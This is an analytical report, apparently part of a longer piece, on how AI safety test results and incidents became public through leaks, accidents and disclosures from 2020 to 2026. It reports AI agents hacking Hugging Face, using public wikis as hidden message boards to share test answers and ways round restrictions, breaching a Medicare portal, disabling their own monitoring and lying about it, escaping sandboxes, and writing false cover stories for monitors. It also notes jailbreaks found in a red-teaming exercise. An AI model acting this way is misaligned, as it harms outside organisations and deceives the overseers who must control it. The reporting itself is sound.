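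One of the leaked results came from an experiment. Teenagers had told Facebook that "like" counts made them anxious, so the company tried hiding the counts. Staff told Zuckerberg in 2020 that this had not changed overall well-being. Senior executives argued for launching the feature anyway because the press and parents would see it as a sign that Instagram cared. When it launched in May 2021, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, publicly acknowledged that it had little effect on how users felt, but the executives' reasons for launching it became public through the leak.

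Haugen said in her *Opening Statement to Senate Committee on Commerce, Science & Transportation* (Haugen, 2021) that "almost no one outside of Facebook knows what happens inside Facebook". AIWI's *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?* credits her testimony with directly shaping the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. This probably overstates her influence, because drafts of both laws were already public when the Journal's stories appeared. However, her evidence may well have affected the final versions.

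### The paper Google blocked

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team. In November 2020 her superiors ordered her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the account she had sent to colleagues. She wrote that she had asked more than 30 researchers for comments and had told the publicity and policy staff about the paper before writing it. Google then gave her about a week to retract it. Her manager offered to read her the objections from a confidential document but would not say who had written them.

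Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave staff a different account. He said the authors had shared the paper a day before their deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on reducing the models' energy use and bias. Gebru left on 2 December. She says Google fired her, while Dean said she had resigned after the company refused her conditions for staying.

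The press got the paper from Emily Bender, a co-author at the University of Washington. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes its four main concerns: the cost and energy use of training large models, the prejudice they absorb from internet text, the research effort they draw away from other approaches, and how easily their fluent writing can fool people. The paper drew on 128 references to take stock of existing research, and it did not report a secret test of a Google product.

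Bender didn't work for Google and was sharing her own work, so this was hardly a leak of Google's information. The internal emails were closer to a leak, and they revealed how Google reviewed research. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded that reviewers had always checked Le Roux's papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

Google also failed to prevent the paper's publication. A computer science conference had accepted it by February 2021, according to Tech Brew's *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021). A company can do little to suppress an argument that rests on public sources and has authors outside the company, but it has much more control over a test result when only its own staff have the data.

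### Shane Jones's tests of Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, spent months testing Copilot Designer, the company's image generator built on OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. He found that it produced disturbing pictures in response to harmless prompts. The prompt "car accident", for example, sometimes produced a picture with a sexually objectified woman, according to an Associated Press story carried by the television station WHDH. Prompts about abortion rights tended to produce demons and monsters, AIWI reports.

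Jones first raised the matter with managers at Microsoft, who told him to take it to OpenAI. OpenAI didn't reply. On 14 December 2023 he published a letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3 until it was safer. Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it, and he did. He then wrote to members of Congress and asked the government to set up a system for reporting AI risks without fear of retaliation, as GeekWire reported.

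Fortune (2024) reported that in March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and that the agency confirmed to the Associated Press that it had received his letter. He wanted Microsoft to rate the app for adults only, because its Android version was rated suitable for everyone. He also wanted an independent review of how the company handled reports of AI incidents, according to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*.

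OpenAI said it had investigated the technique Jones reported and that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns. According to AIWI, the product stayed on the market, though some of its safety features later changed.

Jones disclosed real test results, but whether they were internal is debatable. He told Microsoft's board that he worked on red teaming, which means attacking a product to find its weaknesses, but he tested Copilot Designer in his free time, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Engineer Says Copilot Needs Better Safeguards Against Violent Content*. Anybody with the app could have typed "car accident" and seen the results, so this part of the case resembles outside discovery. The inside information was that Microsoft had heard about the problem months earlier and was still selling the tool as suitable for everyone.

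### What insiders said about OpenAI

In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's safety testing told the Financial Times that the company had drastically shortened it. Staff and outside groups now had days to examine a new model, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the story. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, released in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one tester called the new pace "reckless".

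According to AIWI's *Anonymous Sources*, the sources also said that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of its models instead of the ones it released. This could matter a great deal, because further training can change what a model will do. The sources added that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the six-month period, so a test lasting a few days might have missed them.

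OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. Shorter testing isn't necessarily worse, particularly if computers now do work that people used to do. But the claim that testing had become shorter is quite well supported. Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and AIWI notes that METR, one of OpenAI's outside evaluators, corroborated the claim. Fortune (2024) had also reported, from unnamed sources, that staff had only nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch. The sources did not name a danger that the rushed tests missed, which would have made the story more alarming.

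Wired published a second anonymous account of OpenAI in December 2025. Four people said that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that this reluctance contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, departed in September with a message describing a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope.

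DigiconAsia's *Economist's real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025) says the account rested on internal documents as well as the four sources, and mentions scaled-back studies of which jobs are vulnerable. But the story is mainly about OpenAI's decisions on what to publish. Readers learned that the company might be holding back unwelcome findings, but not what they were. The unpublished work could contain strong evidence of job losses, or it could be weak enough that a careful editor would also have rejected it.

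### Meta's chatbot rules and xAI's abusive images

Meta, Facebook's parent company, had an internal document of about 200 pages on what its chatbots were allowed to say. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the rules permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, some racist statements, and false medical information if it came with a disclaimer. Meta's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to AIWI, which attributes the leak to an anonymous employee.

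Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and revised it. Forty-four state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and a Senate investigation followed. This case had perhaps the clearest effect of all the AI cases here, partly because a written rule is hard to dispute, whereas Facebook could reasonably dispute what its Instagram surveys meant. But the document was a policy, not a test result, and it didn't show how often the chatbots had behaved this way with real children.

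The accounts from Elon Musk's company xAI mostly describe incidents. In September 2025 Business Insider published a story based on interviews with more than 30 current and former workers who had helped to train Grok, the company's chatbot. Workers described users asking Grok for sexual images of children, and some said that it had produced such material. In 2024 xAI made no reports to the American centre that collects evidence of child sexual abuse online. Other companies sent the centre about 67,000 AI-related reports that year. The lack of reports from xAI is worrying, but the company may have found very little, not looked, or looked and failed to report what it found.

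In February 2026, more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and its sister company X gave the Washington Post further details and some internal documents. They said that safety staff had repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could be used to make abusive images of children, and that the safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. In January, after a public outcry over fake nude pictures, X had said it was blocking Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

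In its summary of this case, AIWI also says that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to undress people, but it doesn't say who measured that rate. The figure is a leaked safety test result, and one of the most serious in this period, if it came from xAI's staff, but an outside discovery if outsiders measured it by trying the public product. The case is therefore best recorded as unclear.

French police raided xAI's offices days after the Post's story, and AIWI lists the raid among the story's consequences. The story is unlikely to have caused it, because by AIWI's account French prosecutors were already investigating after the earlier scandal over fake images.

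### An unpublished government exercise

In October 2024 a few dozen people spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. They found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. The organisers' report never came out, and the public learned about it only when Wired reported on it in August 2025.

The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* summarises Wired's account. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, ran the study with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises AI testing. The systems tested included Meta's Llama language model and Synthesia's tool for generating video avatars. Participants could get Llama to explain how to join terrorist groups by writing to it in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems revealed personal data or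 gave guidance on cyberattacks.

The organisers have published their own short description, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025). It reports that four companies applied to have their products tested. The testers came from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online contest and worked in two teams. They also judged whether NIST's list of AI risks was useful for this kind of work. The paper does not give the figure of 139, and it identifies the partner only as an "undisclosed U.S. government partner". Kennedy and colleagues presented the work at a workshop in 2025, so some of the results may have reached specialists there.

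A participant confirmed the central claim in *unofficial publication* (2025), a short blog post, writing that the report documenting the team's exploits "was never published". The participant noted that this was in January 2025, when the Trump administration took office.

Wired's sources said officials had withheld the report to avoid a clash with the new administration. One suspected that the objection was to topics such as diversity. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had been very difficult under President Biden too, which suggests that the change of government wasn't the only obstacle. NIST and its parent department declined to comment. NIST has published *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues), a report on its related pilot programme. The pilot covered seven applications and used milder scenarios, such as whether a television guide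 would reveal spoilers.

The figure of 139 is the number of successful methods. It doesn't measure how often each method works or how much harm it could do, and readers can't compare the four products without seeing the report. The leak was most useful for revealing that the report existed, because outsiders can now ask for it.

### The Claude Mythos draft

In March 2026 Fortune found a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet revealed. The draft was among nearly 3,000 unpublished files that Anthropic had left where anyone could search them. Security researchers Roy Paz of the firm LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge separately found and reviewed the material.

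The software that Anthropic used for its blog made every uploaded file public unless the user changed a setting, so the files were exposed by accident and not leaked by an insider (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). Anthropic blamed "human error", closed public access after Fortune contacted it, and confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers.

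The draft included conclusions from safety testing. Anthropic had written that Mythos was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and was an early sign of models that could exploit security flaws faster than defenders could respond. The company therefore planned to give defenders access first. It also claimed in the draft that Mythos had "dramatically higher scores" than its best earlier model on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity.

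This material had a publication date and headings, and Anthropic described it as content it was considering for publication, so the accident seems to have brought an announcement forward. That is probably typical of accidents with company websites, because staff rarely put findings they intend to keep secret into the publishing system. The other files included old banners and logos, plans for a retreat for European chief executives, and an item about an employee's parental leave.

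Five days later, Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). This second exposure did not involve safety tests.

### How few of the cases revealed a test result

The table sorts the nine cases by the main information that came out.

| Case | What came out | Kind of content | Route |
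|---|---|---|---|
| Haugen, Facebook | Studies of teenagers on Instagram | Test results | Leak |
| Gebru, Google | Review of AI risks, internal emails | Opinion and process | Outside co-author, leaked emails |
| Jones, Microsoft | Harmful images from a public tool | Test results, perhaps his own | Public letters |
| OpenAI testing time | Shorter safety tests | Process | Leak |
| Meta chatbot rules | Permitted conversations with children | Policy | Leak |
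| xAI | Abusive images, a tiny safety team | Incidents and process | Leak |
| OpenAI economic research | Reluctance to publish | Process | Leak |
| Red-teaming exercise | 139 ways around safeguards | Test results | Leak about an unpublished report |
| Claude Mythos | Draft claims about hacking ability | Summary of test results | Accident |

Four of the nine cases involved test results, but only Haugen's was clearly a leak of a company's internal results. Even that leak came from a social media company and concerned surveys of users. Jones may have done his tests as a private user, a government agency and a nonprofit ran the red-teaming exercise, and Anthropic released the Mythos draft by mistake. If xAI measured Grok's 90% compliance rate itself, that would be a second clear case.

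Other well-known disclosures follow the same pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, for instance, drew attention to a contract rather than to test results. Results about performance, rather than safety, do sometimes leak. In May 2025, anonymous engineers told the Wall Street Journal that Meta's unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth model was not ready.

One plausible reason insiders talk about policies and processes more than results is that leaked results are easier to trace. Only a handful of employees may have seen a particular score, whereas hundreds may know that testing has become rushed. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security staff have searched for leakers by feeding news articles to a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages and documents, and using it to identify who had had access to the leaked information. Reporters may also prefer an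 easy-to-follow story about testing time being cut from months to days over a technical result that needs a long explanation.

A less troubling possibility is that AI developers already publish most of their serious results, so insiders have fewer findings to leak. The leaks can't show whether this is true, because people who complain about a company's decisions are not a random sample of those who have seen its data.

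## How test findings became public at OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly had to account for unauthorised actions by their AI agents. For several of these episodes, the date when the company knew can be compared with the date when the public knew. A victim, outside researchers and the companies themselves revealed most of the episodes. Insiders also talked to reporters, but mostly gave them general information.

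### The break-in at Hugging Face

Around 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which runs a large website for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents took credentials and copied private data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and the agents were looking for the test's answers.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) first made the break-in public on 16 July. The company had logged more than 17,000 actions by the attacker and could tell that an AI system had carried them out, but it didn't know whose. It had already reported the break-in to law enforcement.

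OpenAI did not at first know that its own agents were involved in the attack on Hugging Face. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to find out whether the attacker had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to strange behaviour by agents on its own systems. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attacker. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

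In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which could easily have led readers to conclude that OpenAI caught the break-in by itself. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, unnamed sources told Reuters that OpenAI had been unaware of the break-in until Hugging Face, the victim, posted about it. OpenAI's own timeline supports their account. Its investigation began with an alert from its own tool, but that alert came three days after Hugging Face's post.

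The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* pointed out that the first announcement also left out what data the agents had accessed and how long they had been inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI added details in updates on 28 and 29 July, a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and a 37-page technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

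According to one of the July updates, the more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. It would therefore probably never have had a system card. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, the public might never have heard about them.

The technical report also contained older findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes two of them. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board inside the company's network, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about the message board, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, which may have made the behaviour more common.

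The May observation is closer to an internal safety finding than the break-in, because staff noticed worrying behaviour before it harmed anyone outside the company. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the message board after a little over two months and the missed warnings after about three, but by then it was explaining a break-in that another company had already announced.

### Anthropic checks its own tests

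Anthropic started reviewing its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the end of the month, it had disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during testing (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*, 2026). Axios reports that Meta made a similar admission in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

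On 10 August, members of Congress wrote to Anthropic to ask for more information and complained that it had not released the relevant logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A follow-up letter from the same office gives some of Anthropic's answers, including that the earliest incident happened in April and that nobody at the company noticed it for about three months. The letter also quotes an account of a model that determined its next step would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, and then reasoned its way to the conclusion that they were simulated.

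According to the follow-up letter, nothing in the answers suggests that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught these incidents. That criticism may be too harsh, since the company found all three within about a week of starting to look. But it looked only because of an announcement by OpenAI, and that announcement came after a blog post by Hugging Face, a victim. The post therefore probably led to disclosures by several developers.

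Anthropic's case also shows why secrecy is more fairly measured from the date somebody at the company first learns of an event than from the date it happened. From April to July, no employee knew about the first incident, so none could have leaked it. After that, the company kept it quiet for about a week at most. However, companies often don't publish the date they first learned of an event.

### The German wiki

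In May and June, OpenAI agents made thousands of edits to a German programming wiki that anybody can edit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, writes that the agents had been working on ordinary, harmless web searches. They used the wiki as a message board, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions. According to tbreak (2026), the agents first tried to edit such sites on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May. Researchers later counted more than 15,000 edits.

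Those researchers, who did not work for OpenAI, published their findings on 4 September. Seetharaman and Satter reported the story for Reuters the same day in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. OpenAI acknowledged the episode that weekend.

Accounts differ on how long OpenAI had known about the wiki episode. *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Reuters as reporting that officials had learned of it "weeks ago" and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Five days later, Reuters wrote that the company had stayed silent for months. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI knew before the break-in, partly because somebody using its internet addresses visited the wiki just before the agents stopped writing there. If so, OpenAI kept the episode quiet for at least eight weeks.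 The visit suggests that OpenAI knew but does not prove it, because an internet address does not show who was using it, and the agents' task might have ended on its own.

More sites soon turned up. By 9 September Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI, had counted 18 that OpenAI had not disclosed. A group of volunteers called Swarmchasers traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). These counts may overlap, and they are less certain than the original finding. Nobody had yet linked the activity on most of the volunteers' sites to a particular company.

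Outsiders could do all this because the agents had written on public pages. The same methods would not reveal a poor score on a test inside a company's network. Most of the findings they miss are ones that only a company's employees and partners can see.

### The Australian portal and OpenAI's lists

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

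The New York Times was covering the breach by 23 September. It is unclear whether OpenAI or a reporter first made it public, so its route is best recorded as unknown. It is also unclear when OpenAI's staff discovered the breach, so the three-month delay could mean either that the company hid it all summer or that it found the evidence late and told the Australians promptly.

By then, OpenAI had started publishing cases in batches. According to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026), it released the first six in September and had published 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Most cases therefore became public about three to five months after they happened. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

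Some later disclosures were quicker. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). One of the agents then falsely denied weakening the monitoring. OpenAI's target of publishing within six business days may have helped, but the six days start only when the company marks a case as ready for disclosure, so the target doesn't limit the total delay.

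The published cases are also only part of what OpenAI knew. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, at the start of October, the company announced it had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity". One alert concerned a second Australian government target. One case can affect many organisations, so subtracting 19 from 100 does not give the number of hidden cases. Still, each of those organisations had information it could have published, as Hugging Face did.

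Subpoenas may make more findings public. Alabama's attorney general sent one to OpenAI in August, and California's issued one around the start of October. But subpoenaed documents go to investigators, and the public may not see them until there is a lawsuit or a report.

### Two stories about Astra models

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, told the newspaper that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal also reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

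The public does not usually learn test results for a model that has no system card, but it did here, whether or not an insider tipped off the Journal first. The Journal reported that the model deceived people more often, but not how much more often or in what kinds of test.

The other story looks more like a leak. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a "secret technique" behind the earlier GPT-6 Astra model. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes the article as covering concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor the model. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, so a model that does more of its reasoning without writing it out is harder to check.

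OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days and acknowledged in its own documents that the model was harder to monitor. Mowshowitz was discussing that admission by 6 September. The article therefore revealed the main safety concern less than a week early, although it may also have revealed technical details that OpenAI would never have published. It's unclear whether the source passed on test results or only described how the model worked.

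### What the company knew, and when

The table lists these dates. It counts the break-in and OpenAI's responsibility for it separately because the public learned of them on different days.

| Finding | Happened | Company knew | Public knew | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | About 11–13 July | See next row | 16 July | The victim |
| OpenAI's responsibility for it | About 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI |
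| Message board inside OpenAI | By late May | Late May | 5 August | OpenAI |
| Three Anthropic break-ins | From April | 23 July or later | End of July | Anthropic |
| German wiki | May and June | Disputed | 4 September | Outside researchers |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | Unknown | About 23 September | Unclear |
| OpenAI's 19 published cases | Mostly May and June | Mostly unclear | September to 16 October | OpenAI, some after others |
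| GPT-6.1 Astra's test failures | Unknown | Before 28 September | 28 September | Newspaper, with an official interview |

OpenAI took one day to announce its responsibility for the break-in, but weeks or months to acknowledge the wiki. One explanation is that Hugging Face had already gone public and knew enough to identify OpenAI, whereas nobody was asking about the wiki. Another is that the break-in was much more serious, as Altman called it the most severe incident the company had seen. Both probably mattered, but two cases are too few to show how much each did.

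None of these rows is a clear case of an employee leaking a finding that the company meant to keep secret. However, insiders may have supplied the first tip about the Medicare portal or GPT-6.1 Astra, and companies rarely say when a reporter's call prompted an announcement.

### Tens of thousands of incidents

The largest number of cases reported in this period came from unnamed sources. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something outside evaluators would consider problematic. The cases included agents getting around safeguards, leaving sandboxes and trying to avoid monitoring. Many had not become public, and the sources expected the total to grow.

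The larger number counts something different from the 19. It includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some came from tests in which staff deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most were not known to have caused any harm outside the companies. The sources said that developers run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. A company that ran 500,000 tests and flagged 4% of them would have 20,000 "incidents", even if no one outside the company had noticed anything.

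Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs where the task was impossible to solve without escaping. After enough runs, someone could accurately describe the same result as thousands of attempted escapes, which would alarm people much more than the percentage.

OpenAI's published cases didn't show how many others it was still examining, and the story's sources gave a rough figure. But nobody outside the companies can check that figure, and it doesn't separate the two companies' cases or the serious ones from the trivial. It therefore can't provide the number of serious unpublished findings needed to calculate a leak rate.

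It is also unclear whether the sources were authorised to speak. Some said that OpenAI staff saw the Hugging Face break-in as a one-off and that future disclosures would probably be less severe, which the company may have wanted published. Others said they had little confidence in the companies' ability to prevent misbehaviour. In the same article, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed on the record that the company was pausing training of its most capable models.

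### Fears about unreleased models

On 24 November, Mills published a second story, *AI employees sound alarm* (2026), based on more than two dozen sources. The sources said OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, or to train them at all.

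Much of this was opinion, and the employees disagreed with each other. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

A few of the statements described test findings. Sources said that the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If this is accurate, it is among the most serious safety information to come out in 2026. But the story included no test names, rates or documents, so readers cannot tell whether a model wrote a false account once in 100,000 runs or every day.

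Both companies responded on the record, and neither disputed the central claim. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow for more security. The following month, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This finding makes the sources' general concern more credible but does not confirm their claims about particular unreleased models.

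The two dozen sources don't necessarily represent two dozen leaks, because some worked outside the two companies and several may have described the same meetings. Their number is better evidence that the fear was widespread than that any one test result was accurate.

### Jacob Coxon's testimony

A video accompanying CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) covered testimony by an "Anthropic whistleblower". This was almost certainly Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and appeared before New York City Council on 5 October. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists no other former Anthropic employee among the witnesses.

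According to BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’*, Coxon told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI systems on the current path, which could end in human extinction. He also called the companies extremely reckless given the stakes. He had made the same general case in his resignation post, where, in passages reproduced by Common Dreams, he questioned whether companies should rush to align superintelligent AI and urged researchers to push for better conditions.

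None of this revealed an unpublished test result. Coxon came closest in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), when he said that models know when researchers are testing them and that this was "just a daily fact" of the work. But researchers had been reporting this for some time. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what would happen if the pressure to race continued.

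Coxon's finances make the warning more credible in one respect. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, so he gave up money to leave and could not profit from exaggerating the power of Anthropic's models. But he still had shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before, and four months is a short time to learn how a company handles its safety findings.

Coxon's warning got far more attention than most disclosures of actual results, although he leaked no safety finding. His resignation post had more than 115 million views by the time Axios spoke to him. Publicity is therefore a poor guide to how much internal information has come out.

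### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Nolan writes that the company alleged they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

All three did work that depended on contact with outsiders. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get several companies to agree not to build models that nobody could monitor. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

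Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side a week later, on 8 October, in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, published in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They added that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was working out its policies as it went along. Balesni had discussed the cross-company work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

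Each described a different reason for his dismissal. Korbak said a manager told him orally that it was for how he had communicated with METR. He answered that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026).

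OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email, so her case did not involve outsiders. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, and the IT staff had failed to remove it. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The three also denied being the source of The Information's article about Astra and said they did not know who was. They argued that they had reason not to leak it, because the article had undermined their own attempts to get companies to limit models that are hard to monitor. This argument is reasonable, but an outsider can't verify it. They also denied telling the media about their dismissals and said that nobody at OpenAI had asked them about a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board.

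OpenAI replied on 9 October, describing a "breach of trust" and saying an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's explanation is hard to reconcile with Korbak's account, unless the manager gave only some of the company's reasons.

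OpenAI has not named the outside organisation, described the information or published the rule that it says the researchers broke. Nolan writes that Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. That would probably not be a safety test result. Nothing has established that the three passed on a safety test result without permission. The recipient may have been an organisation that OpenAI had invited to investigate.

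### Ordinary confidentiality or a warning to staff

OpenAI's explanation is plausible. Any company would worry about details of its computer systems being shared outside the company, and OpenAI had more reason than most because its own agents had recently broken into those systems. Even trustworthy outside safety researchers can lose documents. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI thinks the law probably doesn't protect this kind of sharing, but declined to judge the dismissals without knowing more.

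Parts of the researchers' own letter also support OpenAI's explanation. If policies were changing during the investigation, someone acting in good faith could still have broken one. The three write that staff had been free to raise safety concerns and disagree openly before the dismissals, and that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a public petition about pacing AI development. If OpenAI had been determined to silence its safety staff, it would have had many earlier opportunities.

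Koch, Turner and Scorah think the dismissals show something worse, and point to the timing. Altman had said on 12 September that giving outside evaluators access like an employee's was a great idea, and OpenAI's president had just signed an accord at the White House that included a commitment to work with an independent auditor. Two days later the company dismissed a researcher whose job had been to deal with an outside group of this kind. Koch, Turner and Scorah are hardly neutral, since they help AI whistleblowers to speak out and Turner himself left Google DeepMind and testified as a whistleblower. But their timeline is accurate, and two of the three dismissed researchers say that managers specifically objected to their contact with outside groups.

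The evidence does not settle what OpenAI intended. It would help to know what the written policy was then, whether METR needed the information for its review, and whether other employees had shared similar material without losing their jobs. If many had, OpenAI's choice of these three would look much more suspicious. But most employers would also have fired the three if they had sent out detailed plans of the company's network after being warned not to.

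The effect on other staff depends less on the company's intentions. An employee who works with METR now knows that a colleague in a similar position lost his job, but not what he did wrong. The safest response is to share less, including things the company would have been glad to share. OpenAI could reduce this effect by explaining in general terms which rule the three broke, without revealing the information itself. The letter similarly asks for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

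Leakers at OpenAI also risk being caught by a custom ChatGPT that the company has used to trace them. Its use became public in February 2026, but it is not known whether it played any part in the dismissals. Even if the tool correctly identifies who had access to a document, that doesn't prove who leaked it. Researchers who specialised in monitoring would be on almost any list of people who knew about Astra's reasoning, whether or not they had spoken to a reporter.

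Despite these risks, Mills's sources described their fears about unreleased models less than eight weeks after the dismissals. But they spoke anonymously, and the published story contained no score or document that would have pointed to any of them.

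## How many disclosures from AI companies are known

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, has tried to gather the known cases. It published 22 on 12 March 2026, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *AIWI Publishes AI & Tech Whistleblower Case Studies* (2026). Six involve named whistleblowers, and AIWI classes the other 16 as anonymous.

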